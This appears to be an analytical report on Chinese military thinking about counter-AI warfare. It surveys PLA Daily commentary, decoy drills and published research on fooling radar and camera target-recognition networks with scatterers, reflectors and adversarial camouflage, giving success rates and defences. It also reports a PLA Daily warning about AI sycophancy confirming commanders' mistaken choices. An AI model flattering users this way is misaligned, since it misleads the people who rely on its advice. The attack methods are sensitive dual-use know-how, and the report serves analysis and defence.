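According to Singer and Graham, the PLA Daily article called simultaneous attacks on all three the most reliable way to "break intelligence". The likely reasoning is that each part of an AI system can make up for damage to another. An enemy with corrupted data but plenty of computing power can compare several sensors to weed out the fakes. An enemy that has lost a data centre but still has clean data can switch to a smaller model. Neither remedy works well if false contacts arrive while the computers are overloaded and the model cannot tell which to ignore.

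In practice, the attacks could interfere with each other. Noise strong enough to swamp a radar would also hide the fake launcher that the radar was meant to find, and the enemy would know it was being jammed. A missile strike on a data centre might destroy the model that the attackers had spent months learning to fool. A commander would probably have to stagger the attacks, for instance by deceiving the enemy's sensors first and jamming them only after the enemy had fired at the decoys.

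The scheme is not unique to China. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, includes the same three parts and describes each as open to cyber, physical and electromagnetic attack. Two months before Kang and Li's article, an American commentary from C4ISRNET (2025) proposed polluting language models and using radio-frequency weapons against Chinese AI.

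### Commentary and doctrine

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its editors know what the leadership will tolerate. When they repeatedly publish articles on a subject, officers can assume it is safe to discuss and perhaps useful to study.

The military press has discussed enemy interference with AI for years. In May 2020, a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) wrote that invading and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms based on big data are still fragile when fed "poisonous data" (有毒数据). The column appeared on the Military Forum page, which prints opinion. A year later, the same page carried an enthusiastic article about AI in command. Both pages list Xu Sanfei as the responsible editor, so the continued coverage of AI may partly reflect one person's interests.

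Opinion articles are not orders to PLA units, however often their themes recur. Even "intelligentized warfare" has no official definition in Chinese law or white papers, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, which instead quotes a definition by Li Minghai, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University. If the PLA has not publicly defined its central concept, there is little reason to treat the scheme in Kang and Li's newspaper article as settled doctrine. The PLA may have a classified manual on counter-AI operations, but the article is not evidence of one.

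Singer and Graham go further, writing that the PLA "is teaching troops to fight the model as much as the soldier" and that it assigns work against each part of an enemy's AI. Morris and colleagues describe the May article as a call to develop counter-AI strategies. This reading is safer, because people don't usually call for their army to develop something it already has.

### Decoys at Zhurihe and in drone training

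Singer and Graham begin with an exercise at Zhurihe, a large training base in Inner Mongolia where a Blue Force plays the enemy. At night, Blue fired on the opposing Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy one battery after another. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that more than half of Blue's fire units had already been destroyed. The Red commander explained afterwards that he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue had given away its firing positions by shooting at them.

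The account is reasonable evidence that Red used decoys and that the controllers judged Red to have come out ahead in the exchange, but much weaker evidence that anyone deceived an AI system. Singer and Graham write that the decoys tricked Blue's "AI-assisted targeting", but that phrase is theirs, and the only words they quote from the commander are "professional stand-ins". They don't say what software Blue used, what output it gave for the decoys, or whether a person looking at the same images would have recognized them as fake. Dummy guns fooled human observers long before AI existed. The second half of the trick doesn't need AI either, because artillery radar can trace a shell back to the gun that fired it.

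The result is also open to doubt because Singer and Graham give no date for the exercise, and the controllers decided which units counted as destroyed. If the controllers' rules assumed that Red's return fire was accurate, those rules may have affected the score as much as the decoys did.

In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and its pilots had to tell them apart. Singer and Graham offer this as an example of the PLA putting counter-AI ideas into action. But the drill took place 21 months before Kang and Li's article, and it tested pilots rather than a recognition program. It may reflect the older debate in the military press. It may equally reflect the war in Ukraine, which was then a year and a half old and had given drone forces a reason to practise spotting decoys.

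In that drill the PLA was also practising how to avoid being deceived. Singer and Graham mention a 2024 study with the same aim, in which researchers designed a framework for unmanned underwater vehicles to detect and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. This is closer than the drill to a contest between deception and software, although designing a framework is far from fielding a vehicle that can do this at sea.

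Chinese companies sell equipment for such deception. One of them, JX Gauss, advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. A moving antenna might fool a recognition program, but it would also fool a person with binoculars. Chinese laboratory tests of camouflage against object detectors are better evidence about deceiving AI in particular, because the researchers record the software's output.

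### When a commander should overrule the machine

Similar tricks could also deceive the PLA's own commanders, and PLA Daily has changed its emphasis on how far they should rely on AI. In May 2021 a contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that decisions based only on a commander's experience now seemed "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). The writer said that the time forces needed to observe, decide and act had fallen from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and that drones in the 2020 fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh found and struck targets almost at once.

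By January 2025, PLA Daily was stressing AI's limits. One article, summarised by The Week (2025), argued that people should plan and AI should execute, with commanders making the final decisions to guard against black-box errors. In April, Singer and Graham report, the newspaper warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in a model's training data.

The older complaint persisted. In their review of the May 2025 articles, Morris and colleagues found one that criticised officers for trusting intuition over data. Another, published three days later about a missile brigade's data links, said some officers relied too much on automated systems. The two criticisms are compatible and could even apply to the same officer at different times.

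PLA Daily's proposed remedy is to train officers to recognise and reject bad advice. Instructors would add deception to simulations and run war games between people and machines. Later commentators wanted "cognitive consistency" between an officer and the software. Their war games would include the enemy's likely behaviour, and the software would quickly propose courses of action. Instructors could then see when an officer overrode a wrong proposal and ask why.

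Instructors scoring such a war game would have to count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they override wrong advice. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and the instructors have planted errors in ten of them. An officer who rejects all 100 would get a perfect score if the instructors counted only overrides of wrong advice, despite having rejected 90 good recommendations. The planted errors also have to be believable. Anybody would question a missile launcher reported in the middle of a lake, but a decoy in a sensible firing position is much harder to doubt, especially if the software reports it with high confidence.

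Lack of time is another difficulty. Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a January 2026 test, shown on Chinese state television, in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. If each drone asked for a decision once every ten minutes, the soldier would have three seconds per decision, too little to check a radar image properly. Lieutenant General He Lei, whom Singer and Graham cite, insisted in 2024 that decisions over life and death must stay with people, but that principle means little if they have no time to disagree.

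### The same knowledge in attack and defence

The 2020 column and the 2025 article cover largely the same weaknesses. The columnist worried that poisoned data and hostile intrusion would make military AI unreliable, and that countries would field it anyway for fear of falling behind. Five years later, Kang and Li treated an enemy's dependence on data as an opportunity to attack.

One experiment can help engineers both improve their own software and deceive an enemy's. Suppose they build a decoy launcher and fly their own drone over it, and the drone's recognition software identifies the decoy as a real launcher. They now know that their software needs better training, and they can add images of the decoy to its training data. They also have a decoy that might fool an enemy. The defensive result is more certain, since the offensive one depends on transferability, meaning whether a decoy that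 fools their software also fools the enemy's.

Defenders also have a harder job because they need to find every serious weakness, while an attacker may need only one. They have to keep looking, because a repair that stops one decoy may not stop the next.

RealAI, the company that unlocked phones with specially made glasses, sells RealSafe, a program that automatically builds test cases to fool a model and checks how well the model resists them. Singer and Graham argue that although companies market such tools for defence, the tools also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. This is plausible in general, but it is not evidence that the PLA has used RealSafe that way.

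The PLA's opponents read its publications and have similar ideas about deceiving AI. In a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang Chih-wei's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* urges Taiwan's navy to use data pollution and tactical deception against the PLA's AI for war games and decision-making.

### Articles from 2026

*Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* (Liu, 2026) describes a PLA Daily commentary of 23 April on the American and Israeli war against Iran. PLA Daily argued that the war had integrated AI into the whole cycle of operations for the first time, from intelligence to the assessment of strikes. It urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, above all for situational awareness, and to keep a human in the loop. It also recommended using AI for "anti-AI" strategies that would disrupt the enemy's kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Counter-AI was a small part of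 a long list of uses that included predicting repairs and delivering supplies.

In June the newspaper published an article on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, quotes the article as calling this a "severe threat". A sycophantic model could ignore alternatives and confirm a choice the commander had already made. This undermines the plan to have officers catch the machine's mistakes, since an officer is unlikely to overrule a machine that agrees with him. An enemy who knew what the officer expected to see could place decoys to match. The article listed collateral damage among the possible results, along with miscalculation and losses, so the military press does mention harm to bystanders, though as one of several consequences of bad command decisions.

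Two other PLA Daily articles return to the commander's role. *军规先于算法* (2026), "Military rules before algorithms", argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone, and that a technical lead in AI will not automatically produce fighting ability either. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), on command skills and the challenge of algorithms, says that value judgments and final responsibility should stay with people. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the newspaper can still keep this promise to its readers.

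PLA Daily also prints success stories. *“数智参谋”的算法升级了* (2026) reports on an upgraded AI "staff officer". The journalist describes visiting a workshop late at night and finding a senior engineer staring at code, but identifies the place only as "a certain unit" (某部), so outsiders can't ask anyone there whether the upgrade worked.

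## Experiments on fooling radar target recognition

Laboratory papers are easier to check than newspaper reports because the researchers specify their images and models and report their error rates. Some of the most detailed papers on deceiving and protecting radar recognition come from NUDT, a university run by the PLA.

### Why methods from photography fit radar badly

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) write in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* that the first studies took attacks designed for photographs, such as the fast gradient sign method, and applied them to SAR images. Extremely small changes to the images caused recognition models to fail.

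Those studies exposed a weakness in the models but overlooked what a radar pixel measures. A sticker on a road sign changes only the pixels it covers, and any camera that sees the sign also sees the sticker. A pixel in a SAR image, however, records how much energy one patch of the scene scattered back to the radar. The basic formula lets an attacker change every pixel separately, which means 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 image, a common size in these experiments. To do the same on the ground, the attacker would have to adjust thousands of neighbouring patches of soil, grass and steel, and start again when the aircraft came from another direction. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022), also from NUDT, calls this "a rather costly task".

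Radar processing spreads a strong echo over neighboring pixels, so a single metal corner appears as a bright spot with fainter streaks around it. Some of the borrowed attacks change isolated pixels across the image, a pattern no real object would produce.

Very small changes are also fragile. Peng and colleagues attacked eight models with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that will fool a model, and succeeded 96.1% of the time on average. They then applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and the success rate fell to 4.4%. Radar engineers often filter images to reduce speckle, so they might remove such an attack without knowing about it.

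One response was to confine the changes to the vehicle or a box around it. This reduces the area the attacker can alter, but each pixel in that area can still take any value within the allowed range. A more thorough response was to adjust simulated reflectors instead of pixels.

### The scattering-model attack of 2022

Five researchers at NUDT in Changsha wrote the scattering-model study. They built it on the attributed scattering centre model, which radar engineers already used to describe complicated objects. At high frequencies, a tank's echo is close to the sum of the echoes of a limited number of simple shapes, such as edges, cylinders and corners. The model describes each of these "scatterers" with seven numbers, which give its strength, its position along two axes, its length, its orientation, and how its echo varies with radar frequency and with viewing angle.

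The researchers' program turns these numbers into a small radar picture by imitating the radar's own processing, and adds it to the original image. If *θ* stands for the numbers that describe all the added scatterers and *I*(*θ*) for the resulting picture, the attacker's problem becomes:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *I*(*θ*)), *y*), subject to *θ* staying within set limits and to a maximum number of scatterers

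The basic formula lets the attacker change all 7,744 pixels, but with three scatterers the attacker can adjust at most 21 numbers. The change can be plainly visible in places, but it has to look like the echo of a few simple shapes. The program starts from many random arrangements and works out whether increasing or decreasing each number raises the model's error. It sometimes accepts a step that weakens the attack, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre arrangement.

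The researchers take a shortcut by adding one picture to another. They justify this by the mathematics of radar processing, in which the image of two echoes equals the sum of their separate images. That is true of the waves themselves, but the test images record only brightness. Where a reflector stands on a tank, the two waves could partly cancel each other, and adding brightness values can't reproduce that effect.

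Peng and colleagues used MSTAR, a public American set of radar images of ten ground vehicles. They trained eight neural networks on 2,747 images. Seven of the networks were general designs for photographs, and one, AConvNet, was made for radar. The networks recognised between 96.3% and 98.1% of new images taken from a slightly different vertical angle. For the attack, the researchers chose 1,000 images, a hundred of each vehicle, that all eight networks had classified correctly, so they could attribute every later mistake to the attack.

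When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, one scatterer fooled it 53.7% of the time on average, two scatterers 77.1% and three 87.2%. MobileNetV2, a small network for devices with little computing power, was the most robust, but three scatterers still fooled it 74.8% of the time. In one example, AConvNet misclassified a rocket launcher as a tank with 97.43% confidence.

An earlier method from the same group, which alters the speckle pattern, was more effective than adding scatterers. It fooled the networks 80.0% of the time with a change about the same size as one scatterer, and it survived the median filter better (69.2% against 40.1%). The advantage of a scatterer is that an engineer could at least try to build one, because its seven parameters describe its shape, position and orientation.

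It is doubtful that the engineer would succeed, partly because some of the best scatterer positions in the simulation may be unusable on the ground. The networks were most sensitive to scatterers on the sides of the vehicle and in the radar shadows on and behind it. In a smaller test, single scatterers that started on the vehicle or in its shadow fooled the networks 45.6% of the time, compared with 20.9% for those that started in the open background. But Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that a reflector in a shadow may be physically impossible, since the radar pulse doesn't reach it and it would have nothing to reflect.

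Brightness might help a real attacker more. Recognition software commonly rescales each image to its brightest point, so a scatterer brighter than any point on the vehicle makes the whole vehicle look dimmer. When Peng and colleagues allowed the scatterer to be half a decibel stronger than the vehicle's brightest point, or about 12% in power, the average success rate of a single scatterer rose from 45.6% to 69.0%. Sheet metal can easily produce such strong echoes, but a defender could easily notice them or rescale images differently.

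All of these figures are for an attacker who has the enemy's network. When the researchers built the three scatterers for one network and tried them on another, the average success rate dropped from 87.2% to 25.7%, even though both networks had been trained on the same images.

### How far training restored accuracy

Engineers can harden a network by training it on correctly labeled attacked images. Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet this way with a quick, weak version of their attack, then tested it against the full version, which makes the test fairly demanding. For comparison, they trained another copy on images whose pixels were altered by projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The table gives the percentage of images that each copy classified correctly.

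| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| Pixel changes | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on scatterers raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in each of the three scatterer tests and lowered it by less than one point on unaltered images. Even after this training, three scatterers still fooled the network more than half the time. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 80.7%, down from 91.0% but still high enough to give an operator little warning of an error.

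Each kind of training also failed against the other kind of attack. The copy trained on pixel changes did barely better than the ordinary one against scatterers, and the copy trained on scatterers did much worse than the ordinary one against pixel changes. The PLA would need to know roughly which attack to expect, or train against several at once, which this experiment did not try. Because standard robustness tests often use pixel changes, a hardened network might pass one and still fail when someone placed metal next to a tank.

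### An attacker with only simulated images

*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024), written two years later by much of the same team, criticises an assumption behind nearly all this work, including the team's own. Published experiments assume that the attacker has the victim's network or can train a substitute on the victim's own images. A military protects both, so the researchers consider results obtained this way insignificant or even misleading. Five of the six work at NUDT in Changsha and the sixth at the university's Test Center in Xi'an.

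In their scenario, the attacker owns the vehicle that the enemy's radar is observing. The attacker knows the vehicle's exact shape, so they can simulate how it would appear to a radar. They still have to learn the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle. The researchers think the attacker could get these from intelligence and from the radar's own signals. The attacker then trains a substitute network on the simulated images and attacks that network.

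The experiment used SAMPLE, another public American dataset, which has 1,345 real radar images of ten vehicles and a simulated counterpart for each image. The researchers trained eleven target networks on the real images and three substitutes on the simulated ones. The substitutes recognised over 99.9% of the simulated images but only between 45.58% and 66.47% of the real ones, so the simulation did not fully reproduce the real images.

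For each simulated image, the researchers calculated a change of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, added it to the matching real image and gave the altered image to the eleven target networks. The next table shows the average percentage of altered images that fooled the targets when the substitute was ResNet-18, a widely used network. The last column gives the results after the researchers improved the substitute.

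| Method of attack | Substitute trained on real images | Substitute trained on simulated images | Improved simulated-image substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 51.87 | 24.97 | 47.36 |
| Gradient steps made less sensitive to position (TI) | 78.67 | 42.50 | 56.23 |
| A second network that generates the changes (CDA) | 79.53 | 39.50 | 49.28 |

An attacker without real data thus succeeds about half as often, but can recover some of that loss. Random noise of the same strength fooled the target models less than 0.2% of the time, so even the weakest result in the table comes from features that the simulated and real images share.

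Peng and colleagues improved a substitute by making its gradients steadier. If a little noise in the image completely changes the direction in which the error rises, that direction probably won't carry over to an unknown network either. They added noise to simulated images as a stand-in for real ones, then adjusted the substitute until its gradients agreed with and without the noise while staying close to the original gradients. This required no real images. The best combination, which used a newer substitute called ConvNeXt, fooled the targets 58.34% of the time.

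The authors describe the improved results as close to what an attacker with real data achieves. This is true for PGD, the simplest method in the table, but a gap of more than 20 points remains for the two stronger methods.

A model that recognised real images well was also a poor substitute for building attacks. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on noisy simulated images in the usual way, it recognised 90.91% of the real images, but attacks built on it succeeded only 17.56% of the time. The version that was best for attacks recognised fewer than half of the real images. Learning to train recognisers on simulated data would be useful for a military with few real images, but it does not necessarily enable a laboratory to fool other people's recognisers.

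The most realistic test in the study combined the two approaches. The researchers chose three scatterers using only simulated images, added them to 100 real images and tested the results on four target networks. The scatterers fooled the networks 26.25% of the time, or 35.25% with the improved substitute. For an attacker who has neither the enemy's network nor its data, a success rate of about one in three is a better guide than the earlier study's 87.2%. A commander hiding a missile launcher would not rely on the scatterers, but they might be useful alongside nets and ordinary decoys.

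Two features of the design affect these figures in opposite ways. Because the images come in matched pairs, the attacker in effect knows the angle of every picture in advance, which makes the task easier. In an additional test, the researchers trained the substitute and the targets on different random parts of the data, and the attacks became less successful. However, the researchers trained the target networks on all the real images and then attacked those same images. The networks had already been trained on the correct answers for these images, so they might be easier to fool with new ones.

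### Spotting an attacked image

A defender who can't make a network immune may still be able to notice an attack. The obvious sign would be low confidence, but attacked images often produce very confident mistakes. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* proposes another measure. Before a network reports a confidence, it calculates a raw score for each class, *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ if there are ten classes. The NUDT researchers combine these scores into an "energy":

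*E* = −log(e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*₁₀)

Suppose a classifier scores an ordinary image 12 for "tank" and 0 for each of the other nine classes. Its confidence is 99.99% and the energy is about −12. It then scores an attacked image 6 for "truck" and 0 for each of the others. Its confidence is still 97.8%, but the energy is about −6. Confidence depends only on how the classes compare with each other, whereas energy also reflects how strongly the image resembles anything in the training data.

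The team was mainly interested in attacks confined to the vehicle or its surroundings, since these seemed the most likely to be carried out physically. Two older detectors, which use the network's internal calculations, lost up to about 20% of their performance on these attacks. The energy measure was more stable, and the team improved it by retraining the networks to widen the gap between the energies of ordinary and attacked images.

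The alarm threshold was set to let 95% of ordinary images pass, which is a normal choice in research but could be a burden in service. A command that checked 10,000 ordinary vehicle images a day would have to review 500 false alarms. An alarm also doesn't identify the vehicle, so someone has to do that by other means.

The detector had trouble detecting an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method and, on one network, very small changes. The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to keep the energy low. These attackers succeeded less than 10% of the time, but they used only two simple methods with an added term for energy. The researchers claim only a "preliminary ability" to resist such attackers.

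### Work from late 2025 and early 2026

China's *Journal of Radars* has published much of the Chinese-language research on the subject, including two reviews. The title of one, by Ruan Hang and colleagues (2024), describes a move from the digital to the physical domain. However, *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and Cai, December 2025), a later paper in the same journal whose corresponding author is at NUDT, still alters the image itself.

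Su and colleagues treat deception and concealment as competing aims and search for good compromises between them. When they prioritised deception, their attack cut the networks' average accuracy to 8.96%. At the compromise they recommend, accuracy was 28.81%, and they report that this version still worked against six defences. They also ran an object detector over the altered images to find the point at which software could detect the changes.

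To measure how noticeable the changes would be to people, they used LPIPS, a score based on how human viewers compare ordinary photographs. It may be a poor guide to what a radar analyst would notice, since analysts look for different things. Lemeire and colleagues at Adelaide University in Australia argue that attackers have less need to be subtle with SAR images because people find them so hard to read. An extra bright spot beside a truck, for example, could be a fence post or a toolbox.

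Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University, a civilian university in Shanghai, also aimed for concealment. *SRAW-Attack*, their January 2026 paper, describes a way to warp the image instead of adding anything to it. Their program stretches the middle, where the vehicle is, only slightly and the surrounding ground more. With full access to eight networks, it fooled them 78.62% of the time on average, compared with 74.11% for the next best method. Training one of the networks on pixel changes reduced the attack's success rate against it from 81.73% to 62.95%, so hardening against one sort of attack again gave limited protection against another.

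The Fudan researchers bend the ground more than the vehicle because they found that a network often relies more on the ground. The way the Americans collected the MSTAR images may contribute to this because, as Lemeire and colleagues note, all the images of one vehicle type show the same scene from different angles. A network can therefore score well by recognising the ground around the vehicle. The 2022 finding that scatterers in the background did little harm does not necessarily contradict this, because a single bright spot leaves most of the ground unchanged, while bending the image shifts all of it.

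Zhang and colleagues concede that physically bending a radar image would be difficult. It would require shifting the apparent position of the soil around a vehicle by different amounts in different places. They mention deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends false echoes, as a possible method. For now, their attack is mainly useful for finding out what networks rely on.

The Australian team came closest to using real objects, although they too only simulated them. They modelled trihedral corner reflectors, which are sets of three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows where the radar will be and can point the reflectors at it. Lemeire and colleagues instead looked for a fixed arrangement that would work from any direction. One reflector gives a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so four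 can cover all sides. Their program calculates fifteen paths by which a pulse can bounce off one, two or three of the plates, and then runs the echo through a simulated radar.

Four reflectors fooled AConvNet 69.1% of the time. The NUDT team achieved 91.9% against the same type of network with three scatterers, but it tailored them to each picture, whereas a crew on the ground has to set up its reflectors once and leave them there. The Australian attack still required full access to the network and the radar's technical specifications.

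### No trial with a real radar

Lemeire and colleagues found no published case of anyone flying a radar over a physical version of such an attack. Even the attacks the literature calls "physical" are simulations. In 2022 Peng and colleagues listed a real-world test as future work, and the 2024 study again added calculated changes to existing images. The PLA may still have run a secret trial.

A field trial would introduce problems that the simulations leave out. Wind can move a reflector, and mud or rain can alter its echo. In the 2022 study, scatterers kept working only within a fairly narrow range of positions and strengths, and were more sensitive to a shift towards or away from the radar than to a sideways one. The enemy may also retrain its network between flights.

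Another weakness is the broad definition of "fooled". In the two studies by Peng's group, the network has to assign every picture to one of ten vehicles and has no option for "something else". Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, even if the network mistakes one model of armoured personnel carrier for another, which would do little to protect the crew. An attacker who wants to protect a tank needs the enemy to see a harmless vehicle or nothing at all, and the average success rates don't separate these outcomes from less useful errors.

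The experiments also start late in the recognition process, with images already cropped and centered on a vehicle. The search for objects that stand out comes first, and extra reflectors would make a vehicle stand out more. Reflectors that make the classifier mistake a rocket launcher for a tank could therefore also help the enemy find it. Painted patterns that hide objects from detectors in ordinary camera images address this earlier step.

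### Securing their own systems or defeating others'

The NUDT researchers present their work as defensive. In the 2022 study, Peng and colleagues say that they intend to protect against malicious scatterers and that this is the method's most direct use. They tested a defence on only one network, compared with eight for the attack. The work on energy uses attacks only as test material for a defence.

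The 2024 study fits its stated purpose less well. Peng and colleagues say they want to reveal risks and help people assess robustness, but their experiments measure and improve attacks, and none tests a defence. They focus mainly on fooling a network without access to it or its data, a problem engineers never have with their own network. The results could help those engineers estimate what a foreign army could do, but the method would be at least as useful to a unit that wanted to hide its vehicles from a foreign radar.

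The researchers also released their code and trained models publicly, which an organisation planning to use the technique in secret would probably have avoided. Both studies acknowledge funding from the National Natural Science Foundation, a national research programme and local schemes for young researchers. None of these is a weapons programme, but such grants don't rule out military interest in the results.

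A paper's introduction is weak evidence of motive. Lemeire and colleagues in Adelaide argue most openly for attacking, calling the idea of compromising SAR images "compelling" and saying that such attacks are stealthy and less likely than missiles to escalate a conflict. Many readers would take this as a statement of intent if a Chinese military laboratory had written it. The paper's experiments are similar in kind to those at NUDT.

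The Chinese vocabulary makes the two purposes even harder to separate. The title of the second review in the *Journal of Radars*, by Gao Xunzhang and colleagues (2023), includes the word 对抗, translated as "countermeasures" in the English version. Chinese computer scientists use the same word for "adversarial", as in "adversarial example", and military engineers use it in 电子对抗, "electronic warfare". A Chinese reader could expect an article about testing software, jamming an enemy's radar, or both.

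Peng and colleagues write that target recognition for military use has to be "highly reliable and safe", and they study dangers created by an enemy. Their results also matter for civilians, because a weapon that mistook a bulldozer for a tank could fire a missile at a construction crew. The ten MSTAR vehicles include a bulldozer, the D7. The researchers note that across different attacks and networks, attacked images of it are mostly classified as a truck, an anti-aircraft vehicle or a T-62 tank. They discuss this pattern as a clue to which vehicles resemble each other on radar.

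## Experiments on camouflage that fools object detectors

Unlike the radar researchers, those who work with ordinary cameras have put their patterns on real objects: toy cars, 3D-printed models and, in a test published in March 2026, a full-size Peugeot. They try to fool object detectors, software that searches a scene, draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. A pattern can therefore protect a vehicle by keeping the detector from finding it.

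### Why the pattern covers the whole vehicle

Early attacks on detectors used patches, printed patterns stuck to a flat surface such as a stop sign. A patch on a car's left door is hidden from a camera on the right and appears as a thin strip to a camera in front. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that patches work only from specific angles and on a limited part of the target. Most of that team works at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the "Seven Sons".

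Adversarial camouflage instead covers the bodywork. The designers start with a three-dimensional computer model of a car and a texture, a flat image that wraps around the model like a skin. Their program draws the car from some camera position, places it in a scene and runs a detector on the result. It then works out how to recolour each point of the texture so that the detector does worse, and repeats the process thousands of times from other positions. If *T* is the texture, *c* the camera position and lighting, and *R*(*T*, *c*) the resulting picture, the problem is:

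choose *T* to maximise the average of *L*(*f*(*R*(*T*, *c*)), *y*) over many values of *c*

As before, *f* is the model, *L* its error and *y* the correct answer. Because the program maximises an average, a pattern that works moderately well from every side can score higher than one that works perfectly from the front and fails elsewhere. The colours can change without limit, so the car usually ends up garish, though any person would still recognise it as a car.

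Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose a car fills a box of 100 by 50 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels to one side. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, a ratio of 0.67, so the detection counts. If the box is 40 pixels off, the ratio is 3,000 to 7,000, or 0.43, and the researchers record a failure by the detector. Some attacks therefore count as successful even though the detector still locates the car roughly.

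### The full-coverage method from the Academy of Military Science

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), short for "full-coverage camouflage attack", introduced the method that later Chinese studies often use as a benchmark. Seven of the eight authors belonged to the Defense Innovation Institute of the AMS, and the eighth to Zhejiang University, a civilian institution. AAAI, a leading international AI conference, published the paper in 2022.

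The team trained the pattern on 12,500 images from CARLA, an open-source simulator for self-driving cars, and attacked YOLOv3, a fast and widely used detector. They aimed to move YOLOv3's box away from the car, lower its confidence that the box contained any object, and lower the probability it gave to "car". They also kept neighbouring points similar in colour to make the pattern look more natural. The pattern covered the whole car except the windows, tyres and lights.

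Wang and colleagues then tested the camouflage on four detectors they had not used to design it. In simulation, these correctly detected between 82% and 92% of unpainted cars, but only 29% to 34% of camouflaged ones. An earlier method, DAS, painted just the roof, bonnet and doors, and YOLOv5 still detected 72.58% of its cars. That fell to 60.52% when the team extended DAS to the full body, and to 32.07% with their own full-body pattern. Most of the improvement over DAS therefore came from a better way of calculating the pattern rather than from wider coverage.

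For the physical test, the team printed the pattern on an office laser printer, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 pictures with a phone, citing limited funds. YOLOv5 detected the toy every time without the pattern and 65.28% of the time with it. The other three detectors found the camouflaged toy only 24% to 29% of the time. A toy on a table is an easy test for camouflage because the camera is close and the whole pattern fits on a few sheets of paper.

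Later researchers found weaknesses in the full-coverage pattern. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, show a car in sunshine and in fog and report that only their own pattern worked in both. They chose this illustration to present a competing method, but the difficulty is real because fog washes out the colours on which a pattern depends.

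### A version from an Army university

A second PLA group worked on the same problem at about the same time. Duan, Chen and colleagues presented their method in *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* at IJCAI, another major AI conference, in 2022. Most were from the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing and its Army Military Transportation University in Zhenjiang, and one worked at the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group.

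While the AMS team accepted any error, including a missed car, Duan and colleagues wanted the detector to label the car a "person" from every direction. They designed their pattern against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. Because the detector could be fooled in one region and still recognise the car in another, their program attacked up to 300 overlapping regions at once, and attacking more regions produced a stronger pattern.

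The researchers built a virtual city and rendered each version of a jeep 400 times, in bright and dark conditions and from all around. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms. The researchers pasted the flat patches on every side of the jeep, and the table shows the result for whichever of three existing designs worked best against each detector.

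| Detector | Original paint | Random pattern | Best flat patches | Whole-body pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, version used in the design | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| YOLOv3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The detectors coped with the random pattern, so unusual paintwork alone was not enough to fool them. The whole-body pattern worked best against every detector, but its lead over the patches was large only against the Faster R-CNN family, for which the researchers had designed it. Against YOLOv5 the lead was 0.08 of a point, and only 0.02 from the side. The researchers think the side view is harder to attack because the wheels show. When they mapped which parts of the image influenced a network, they found that the pattern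 had made it rely less on the body and more on the wheels.

They also 3D-printed a small vehicle and filmed it on a turntable. The pattern worked from all sides, but the detector did better as the camera moved away, probably because the camera recorded the pattern less clearly. *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on software that labels a whole picture, reports a success rate of about 66% with a printed model. In simulation, the researchers got Clarifai, a commercial system whose internals they could not see, to give their chosen wrong answer 42% of the time.

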